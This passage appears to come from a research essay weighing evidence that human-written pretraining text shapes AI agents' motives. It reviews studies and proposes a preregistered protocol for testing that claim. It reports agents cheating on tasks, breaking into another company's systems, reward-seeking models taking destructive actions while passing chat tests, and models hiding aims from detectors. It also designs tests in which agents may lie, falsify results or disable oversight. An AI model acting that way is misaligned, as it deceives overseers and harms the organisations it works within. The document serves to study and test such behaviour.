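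Researchers could also vary the pressure directly, by giving agents possible and impossible versions of a task, or by including or leaving out messages from other agents that are already cheating. If agents cheat because they crack under pressure as a person might, signs of panic inside the network should appear before the cheating, and suppressing them should reduce it. This explanation would be hard to apply to an agent that calmly and competently breaks into another company's systems during a task it could have completed honestly.

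### Lakatos on fair and unfair rescues

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos thought that scientists rarely abandon a theory because of one bad result, and that they are often right not to. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of ideas that its supporters won't give up and a protective belt of other assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if the adjustments predict new facts and at least some of these predictions succeed. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain facts that others have already found.

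When Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where to look and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed from its predicted path, they proposed another unseen planet, Vulcan, but nobody found it. Einstein's theory later explained Mercury's orbit without an extra planet. Both proposals were reasonable when astronomers made them, and they learned which one was right by searching for the planets.

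In this dispute, the hard core is the idea that human text shapes an agent's motives. The protective belt consists of assumptions about data, training, model size and tests. Overtraining has so far been a legitimate explanation in the way Neptune was for the irregularities in Uranus's orbit, because it led to a new prediction that was later confirmed.

Defenders can use elasticity to excuse the failure of small installed priors, but its prediction failed in one test. Elasticity predicts that further training on unrelated material should pull a model's behaviour back towards its pretraining level. Tice and colleagues looked for this effect by fine-tuning their finished models further, and didn't find it. The model trained with misaligned examples had the furthest to return, from 21% towards 51%, but it stayed at roughly 21%. Other experiments support elasticity, so one failure does not refute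 it, but anyone who relies on it now has to explain why the effect was absent here.

Lakatos allowed that a degenerating research programme might recover, but he set no time limit for the recovery. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a limit, Lakatos's standard never requires anyone to give up a programme. A defender who explains away a null or mixed result can meet this objection by naming an experiment that would test the explanation and agreeing to drop the explanation if the experiment contradicts it.

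### Does early exposure make bad behaviour easier to remove?

Li and colleagues trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, an internet forum with few rules. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of the mixture, and they trained on each mixture twice. They hypothesized that a concept that is rare in the training data has to share its direction in the network's activity with unrelated concepts, so suppressing it damages those concepts too. With more examples, they expected the concept to get its own direction, which post-training could suppress with less damage to the others.

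The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on one of the two benchmarks. Steering here means shifting the network's activity away from the toxic direction as it generates text.

| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data | 10% toxic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41 | 50 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32 | 29 |
| Imitation of good answers | 39 | 38 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 39 | 27 |
| Weak steering | 36 | 16 |
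| Strong steering | 20 | 3 |

Tice and colleagues found the same reversal that Li and colleagues had already reported. When Tice and colleagues cite that earlier result to explain their own, this is better than an explanation invented to fit their data. Li and colleagues had left open whether their result would extend from toxicity to other kinds of behaviour, and the later finding is some evidence that it does.

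However, the two studies differ in important ways. A model can recognise toxicity from the wording of a sentence, while the misaligned choices in the later study involve deception, power and shutdown. The later study used about 1% misaligned text, while the smallest nonzero share of toxic text in the earlier one was 5%. Li and colleagues also did not vary when the toxic text appeared, so their experiment does not test whether it has to come early.

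Adding misaligned examples late in training left the finished model worse, which suggests that timing matters, but the amount of misaligned data also differed. The model that got these examples throughout training saw about 5.5 billion tokens of them, while the models that got them late saw only half a billion. The larger amount, rather than the earlier start, may have produced the reversal. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving one model the small amount early and another the large amount late.

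The model trained on aligned examples got slightly worse after post-training under some prompts. Tice and colleagues attribute this to their safety training, which mainly covered toxic content and dangerous requests rather than power-seeking or deception. But if that training was too far off the subject to preserve good behaviour in one model, it is odd that it removed so much bad behaviour from another. General helpfulness training might have caused both changes. Repeating the post-training without its safety examples would show whether they contributed.

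The account that Li and colleagues give makes at least four further predictions about these models:

| If clearer concepts explain the reversal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| A simple probe should separate aligned from misaligned actions better in the model with misaligned examples. | Found for toxicity; untested for misaligned AI in the study with the reversal. |
| The benefit should peak at a moderate dose and then shrink. | Toxicity under steering was lowest at 10% toxic data. The later study used one dose throughout training. |
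| Most of the improvement should come from preference training, not imitation. | True of toxicity. Testing the later models between the two stages would show whether it holds there. |
| A clear direction should also make the bad behaviour easier to train in. | Mixed. |

The last row has had too little attention. If post-training can push a prior one way, it can presumably push it the other way too. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the share of misaligned examples in the pretraining of models on an artificial dataset, then trained the models to misbehave in one narrow area. As the share rose from about a third to all of the data, misbehaviour in other areas rose from about 7% to 15% on the hardest task but hardly changed on the easiest. However, when Tice and colleagues trained their four models on harmful advice, the one pretrained with misaligned examples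 was not consistently the worst. They compared only the finished models, so they could have missed a difference in how quickly each became misaligned.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, offer partial support for the idea that a model needs to learn what harm looks like. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on safe text and, starting at different points in training, added harmful material rewritten with warnings or turned into refusals. The base model trained only on safe text was the easiest to lead into harmful answers under ordinary sampling. This doesn't show that raw harmful text helps, because the added material also showed the model how to respond.

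Their other results only partly fit the mechanism. The earlier they introduced this material, the more cleanly a probe could separate safe from harmful text. Starting early also worked best with a search method that steers the model away from harmful continuations as it writes, as expected if the direction is clearer. But under ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that got the material after 20% or 60% of training, not those with the cleanest separation.

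By Lakatos's standard, the explanation is promising but unproven. It predicts new facts, and several of these predictions hold for toxic language, but for misaligned AI it has so far explained only one result, which was already known. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so other researchers could run the probe without any new pretraining.

### The same rescues on the critics' side

Critics can explain away good behaviour by saying the model is not yet capable enough, just as defenders can explain away bad behaviour by saying the model was too small. The critic's explanation is fair if it names the missing capability, says how to measure it, and predicts what agents should do as they approach it. For example, a critic might hold that hidden goals appear only in agents that can work alone for a month. The critic should then say whether agents that can work alone for a day should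 show early signs of hidden goals or none. A critic who predicts none can discount today's good behaviour, but can't then cite the July attack as support.

There is a serious possibility that a model that behaves well in conversation is hiding its aims. Baines and colleagues mention Hacker-Opus, a model that Qi and colleagues deliberately trained to seek reward. It took destructive actions to get reward, but looked the same as the ordinary comparison model in chat-based tests. A critic is therefore right to say that a clean record in conversation proves little.

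Explaining away a null result is unfair when no test could count against the explanation. Suppose a detector catches 90% of models that researchers have trained to hide an aim and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If it finds nothing in a new model, the odds that the model is hiding an aim fall by a factor of about 9.5 (0.95/0.10). A critic can object that a more capable model would fool the detector, and can support this by building such a model or by showing that the detector catches fewer of the models trained to hide an aim as they become more capable. But if the critic just assumes that a model hiding an aim would fool every detector, no clean result can lower the odds.

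## Predictions fixed in advance: what preregistration could settle

The usual way to prevent explanations invented after a result is to have researchers commit to their predictions beforehand. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) describes preregistration, the simplest way to do this. Researchers post their hypotheses, design and planned analysis on a public platform that records the date before they start their experiments. They then follow the plan as closely as they can and report any departures. They may still explore the data afterwards, but readers can tell the findings they predicted from those they noticed later.

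In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan before anyone collects data, and decides then whether to publish the paper. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, the journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and over 300 journals now offer it. If the plan can answer a worthwhile question, the editors promise to publish the paper whatever the results, provided the authors keep to the agreed methods. Authors then have no reason to withhold a null result.

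The registered-report format seems to make a large difference to how often results are positive. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is hard to believe, because if experiments detect real effects 80% of the time, even a field that tested only true hypotheses would get positive results 80% of the time. If experiments also give false alarms 5% of the time, 44% is what one would expect when 52% of the hypotheses are true ($0.52 \times 0.8 + 0.48 \times 0.05 = 0.44$). But researchers choose the format and may prefer it for their riskier ideas, so less biased reporting may not explain the whole difference.

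Studies that include ordinary preregistration find smaller differences. *Preregistration in practice* cites one by Schäfer and Schwarz, in which 64% of preregistered papers had positive results, compared with 79% of other papers, and the median effect was less than half as large in the preregistered ones. In a study described in *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability*, 353 researchers rated registered reports as more rigorous than standard papers on similar topics, and equally novel.

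### Rivals who agree on a test

Preregistration commits the people who run an experiment, but their opponents can still reject the design once they see the result. In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides design the test together and agree in advance what each outcome would mean. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman coined the term in the 1980s, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023). *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) lists loss aversion and envy among the topics researchers have since studied this way.

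The best-known recent case comes from consciousness research. The field needed such a test because a survey of more than 400 experiments had found that one could largely predict from an experiment's design alone which theory it would support. The Cogitate Consortium brought together supporters of two theories and a group of neutral researchers. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts it widely, and the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part. According to integrated information theory, consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself, and the theory's supporters place consciousness mainly towards the back of the cortex.

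*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. Neutral teams recorded the brain activity of 256 people as they looked at faces, objects, letters and invented symbols for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds. Both camps had registered three predictions, with rules for passing and failing. For two of the three recording methods, the teams tuned their analysis on a third of the data and then ran it on the rest.

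Each theory failed an important test, and Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back of the brain would stay synchronised for as long as a picture was visible, but the synchrony was brief. Workspace theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was generally missing.

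Kahneman had warned the project's leaders that adversaries don't change their minds. When a result goes against them, he said, "their IQ leaps 15 points". At the public announcement in 2023, Melanie Boly, a supporter of integrated information theory, said the results corroborated the theory's overall claim, and suggested that limited sampling might explain the missing synchrony. The concern about sampling was reasonable, because only 12 of the electrodes implanted in patients were in the early visual areas that mattered for the prediction, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex.

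Stanislas Dehaene, the main developer of workspace theory, replied in the supplement to *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). He suggested that participants had stopped thinking about a picture before it disappeared, so they never consciously noticed it go. By Lakatos's standard this is a fair rescue, because Dehaene also proposed a way to test it, by having the object slip behind a screen to make its disappearance more interesting. But the experiment was designed on the assumption that people would be conscious of each picture for as long as it was visible. If the two camps had agreed beforehand on a way to check this assumption, they would have known whether Dehaene could use this explanation.

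Choosing what to test was also difficult. The experiment tested each theory's predictions about where and when brain activity would occur, so a theory's supporters can change those details and keep its central idea. Joel Snyder, a psychologist quoted by The New York Times (2025), objected that other theories could have produced the same predictions. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* argues that the more important lesson concerns the measurements. The work continues with a second experiment on people and a protocol for monkeys and mice, *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026).

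The neuroscientist Anil Seth told The New York Times that the most one can hope for is that "other people may change their minds". That would still matter a lot in the dispute over human-derived priors, because many people who build, buy or regulate agents have no theory to defend.

### Preregistration in AI research

Preregistration is unusual in machine learning. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) cites two NeurIPS workshops, held in 2020 and 2021, that presented it as an alternative way to publish research. *Reproducibility* (2025) reports that AI research venues still don't require it.

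Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on AI agents need preregistration more than most experiments do. Running another version takes seconds and costs pennies, and researchers can vary the model, the prompt, the sampling settings and the treatment of refusals. She tested 2,430 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull people's estimates towards it. Depending on the version, a researcher could have reported strong human-like anchoring, no anchoring, or the reverse effect. A researcher could also have picked three models that agreed and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

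Her template requires the exact model version and the full text of every prompt. Researchers also have to disclose how many prompts and models they tried in pilot tests. If another model grades the answers, they must specify its version and instructions in advance too.

*IatroBench*, one of several preregistered studies from 2026, tests whether language models leave out clinical information that people need. Its registered plan excluded empty replies, but the final analysis counted GPT-5.2's empty replies as harmful. The paper discloses the change and reports that under the original rule, five of six models showed the predicted harm, while GPT-5.2 narrowly did not ($p = 0.08$). Without the registration, readers would not have known that GPT-5.2's result depended on this choice.

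*The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports the outcomes of its registered predictions about the inside of language models, including several null results and one small change in the wrong direction. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) has a design closer to what this dispute needs. It registered two pairs of competing accounts of how models handle people's motives, along with the results that would favor each account. The data supported one account for two of the motives and a different account for the other two. Neither study trained models on different pretraining text, and no preregistered test of the human-prior claim seems to exist.

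Registration also makes people think about confounds before they spend money. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to repair a misaligned model almost immediately, but later traced most of this effect to the length of the responses in the training data. A plan for testing the human-prior claim should therefore match document and answer lengths across arms.

### An illustrative protocol

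The following protocol is an illustration with invented thresholds. Both sides would have to negotiate the actual thresholds before a neutral team ran the experiment.

The team would pretrain models of about 7 billion parameters in two arms. The human-prior arm would learn from ordinary web text. The control arm would learn from the same amount of text, with nearly all writing about human motives replaced by code, manuals and technical papers of similar length. The team would remove most text about AI from both arms, because Tice and colleagues' results suggest that such text can itself raise the misbehaviour rate. The team would allow at most one passage in 10,000 of the control's training data to concern human motives. If readers found none in a random sample of 30,000 passages, the team could be about 95% confident that the data met this limit ($0.9999^{30{,}000} \approx 0.05$).

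Both arms would get the same post-training on technical conversations that contained no moral advice. The team would then check that the models were equally able to read emails, use tools and carry out the harmful actions in the tests when told these were authorised. Both arms would have to complete those actions at least 70% of the time, and their success rates could not differ by more than 5 percentage points. If the control fell short, the team could train it for up to 20% longer on its own kind of text. If it still fell short, the study would end without a verdict.

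Next, every model would go through 8,000 steps of RL on coding and office tasks, with tests before the RL, after 2,000 steps and at the end. The reward would depend only on a task's automatic checks, and a model could pass 5% of the tasks by cheating. At 8,000 steps, the invented curves for a plateau and a steady halving are 7 points apart, enough for this experiment to distinguish them in most cases.

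A separate group would write the tests without seeing the training documents and deposit an encrypted copy before training began. The tests would put the agent in simulated companies, on a sealed network, where it could lie, falsify results or disable oversight. Some versions would let it report honestly that a task was impossible. Some would resemble the RL tasks, because a model can behave well everywhere except in situations like those it was trained on. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which misalignment remained after measures against it but appeared only in response to particular triggers, some of them harmless prompts.

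The main measure would be the safety gap after 8,000 steps. The team would divide each model's misbehaviour rate by its success rate when told to act, to adjust for remaining differences in ability. The gap before RL would test the causal and directional versions of the claim. The sufficient version would pass if the 95% confidence interval for the human-prior arm's final rate was entirely below 1%, and fail if it was entirely above.

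The team would treat 5 points as the smallest gap that matters and use it as the margin in an equivalence test. They would report a gap if the estimate was at least 5 points and the 90% confidence interval excluded zero. A result that met neither criterion would be inconclusive. With 18 runs per arm and the run-to-run variation assumed earlier, an estimate within about 2 points of zero would count as equality. If the true gap were 8 points, the team would report a gap about 96% of the time. If both rates were below 5%, they would use the ratio of the rates instead and treat the rates as equal if they differed by less than a factor of two.

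The team would stop after 18 runs per arm and would not compare the arms before then. After six runs per arm, a statistician could measure the variation within each arm, without seeing the difference between the arms, and recalculate how many runs the study needs. If the study turned out to need 69 runs per arm, the team would stop and publish what it had found. It would also stop immediately if an agent reached a real computer outside the test network.

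Finally, preregistration would limit how each side could explain away an unfavourable result. Defenders could no longer say that the data were not human enough, the model was too small, it had too much or too little RL, or the tests were artificial, because they would have approved these choices beforehand. They could blame pressure only if giving agents an honest way out sharply reduced cheating. Critics could not dismiss a lasting gap by saying that 8,000 steps were too few for a fair test of current agents. They could claim that the models were hiding their aims only if an agreed detector found signs of it. Either side could appeal to test recognition only if a probe showed that one arm recognised the tests at least 10 points more often than the other.

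### What each outcome would count for

The two sides would also register how they would interpret each outcome. In the table, "safe" means below the 1% bar. A gap lasts or closes only if it favoured the human-prior arm before RL, and it is reversed if that arm did worse at every stage.

| Outcome | Causal | Directional | Persistent | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates at every stage | Counts against: the data made no difference. | Counts against: human text gave no advantage. | Counts against: there was no effect to last. | Silent: equal rates can be high or low. |
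| A gap that lasts | Supports: the data changed behaviour. | Supports: the human-prior arm behaved better. | Supports: the effect survived heavy RL. | Silent: the better arm may still be unsafe. |
| A gap that closes with both safe | Supports: the data mattered before RL. | Supports: the early gap favoured human text. | Counts against: RL removed the difference. | Supports, weakly: the agent met the bar, but so did the control. |
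| A gap that closes with both unsafe | Supports: the data mattered before RL. | Supports: the early gap favoured human text. | Counts against: the advantage disappeared. | Counts against: the agent missed the bar. |
| A reversed gap | Supports: the data changed behaviour. | Counts against: human text made the agent worse. | Supports, in a narrow sense: an effect lasted, but a harmful one. | Silent: even the worse arm may meet the bar. |
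| Human-like misbehaviour at a high rate | Supports, weakly: the style hints at human text as the source. | Silent: the control may be worse. | Silent: the style of an action doesn't show whether a gap lasted. | Counts against: the rate is too high, whatever the style. |

The outcome in the last row can occur alongside any other except the one in which the gap closes and both arms are safe. Blind raters would have to judge the actions human-like, and even then the comparison with the control would be much better evidence for the causal version.

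No outcome supports all four versions, and each version has at least one outcome that counts against it. The persistent version can be falsified in the most ways, since it fails if the rates are equal or if the gap closes at either level.

### Probabilities written down first

Before the first training run, each side would write down its probability for each outcome. These invented figures are for a defender of the persistent version and a critic who expects RL to erase the advantage.

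| Outcome | Defender | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Equal rates at every stage | 5% | 15% |
| A gap that lasts | 50% | 10% |
| A gap that closes with both safe | 15% | 10% |
| A gap that closes with both unsafe | 5% | 40% |
| A reversed gap | 5% | 5% |
| Inconclusive or anything else | 20% | 20% |

Suppose the gap closes with both arms unsafe. The defender gave this a probability of 0.05 and the critic 0.40, so the odds on the defender's view fall by a factor of eight. For a reader who began at even odds:

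$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.05}{0.40} = \frac{1}{8}$$

That reader's confidence drops from 50% to about 11%. Someone who had been 80% sure that the defender was right should drop to about 33%. If the gap had lasted instead, the odds would have risen fivefold, and the reader who started at 50% would have reached 83%. An inconclusive result or a reversed gap would leave the odds unchanged, because both sides had given each of these outcomes the same probability.

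Either side could protect itself by reporting probabilities more spread out than its beliefs. One way to discourage this is to score each side on the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome that occurred, because forecasters then get the best score on average by reporting what they believe. Here the defender would score $\log_2 0.05 \approx -4.3$ and the critic $\log_2 0.40 \approx -1.3$.

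### Objections to the plan

Money is the most obvious difficulty. At the costs given earlier, pretraining 36 models would cost about $1.26 million before any RL or testing. The two sides could register a first stage of three runs per arm, at about $210,000, which would usually reveal a gap of 15 points. They would have to include this stage in the stopping rule and set a stricter threshold for it, and it could not show that the arms are equal. Registration is cheap by comparison, although *Reproducibility* notes that it can add stress and make projects take longer. It may also save money, because reviewers can find a flaw before a million dollars is spent on training.

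Another objection is that the models may change before the study ends. This is a serious problem for anyone testing a commercial model over the internet, since its developer can update or withdraw it. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) reports registered studies that simulate groups of language-model agents, and the plan for one of them includes two documented updates for replaced models. The protocol above avoids the problem because the team trains its own models and keeps every version. Companies will be selling newer models by the time the study ends, so the results will be most useful if the plan also states which features of a newer model would make the results out of date.

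Developers also hold the data and models that matter most. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) calls on alignment researchers to preregister their protocols and release their data, but acknowledges that confidentiality restricts access to the most capable systems. Companies could still register plans without publishing them immediately. According to *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021), one platform lets researchers keep a plan private for up to four years, and another indefinitely. A company could abuse this by registering ten plans and revealing only the one that worked, so an outside body should at least publish the number of plans registered. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that companies test each other's models, and cites a pilot by Anthropic and OpenAI. But tests of finished models can't show what the pretraining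 data contributed, so at least one company would have to train a control arm.

Researchers in a young field also need to explore. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) argues that copying preregistration directly from epidemiology would probably be impractical because model development is inherently exploratory. It suggests alternatives such as regularly releasing new test data. But researchers can explore first and preregister afterwards. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) studied whether a speaker's degree of certainty survives when a model compresses its memory. It found no effect with ten test claims, then found one with fifty new claims. The researchers recognised that they might have unconsciously written claims that would produce the effect, so they registered a replication. They predicted an effect of between 8 and 25 points and promised to withdraw their headline claim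 if a significance test failed. The replication found an effect of 15.6 points. A team testing the human-prior claim could likewise explore freely on small pilot models, then register its plan for the expensive ones.

The hardest objection is that models of 7 billion parameters are very different from the agents people worry about. Preregistering a trend with model size would partly answer it. The team could train both arms at 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the two sides could say beforehand whether they expect the gap to grow or shrink as the models get larger. A developer could then train one much larger pair. A single pair leaves an uncertainty of about 14 points, so it could confirm only a large gap, but a defender would find it hard to explain a reversal of that size.

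The experiment would not test the superintelligence that Byrnes has in mind. He doesn't count the good behaviour of current models as evidence about it, and he could fairly say the same of a lasting gap. But then he couldn't cite a gap that closed as evidence for his forecast either. He could make the experiment more relevant to his view by naming an amount of RL, or a level of ability beyond the base model's, at which he would expect the gap to close.
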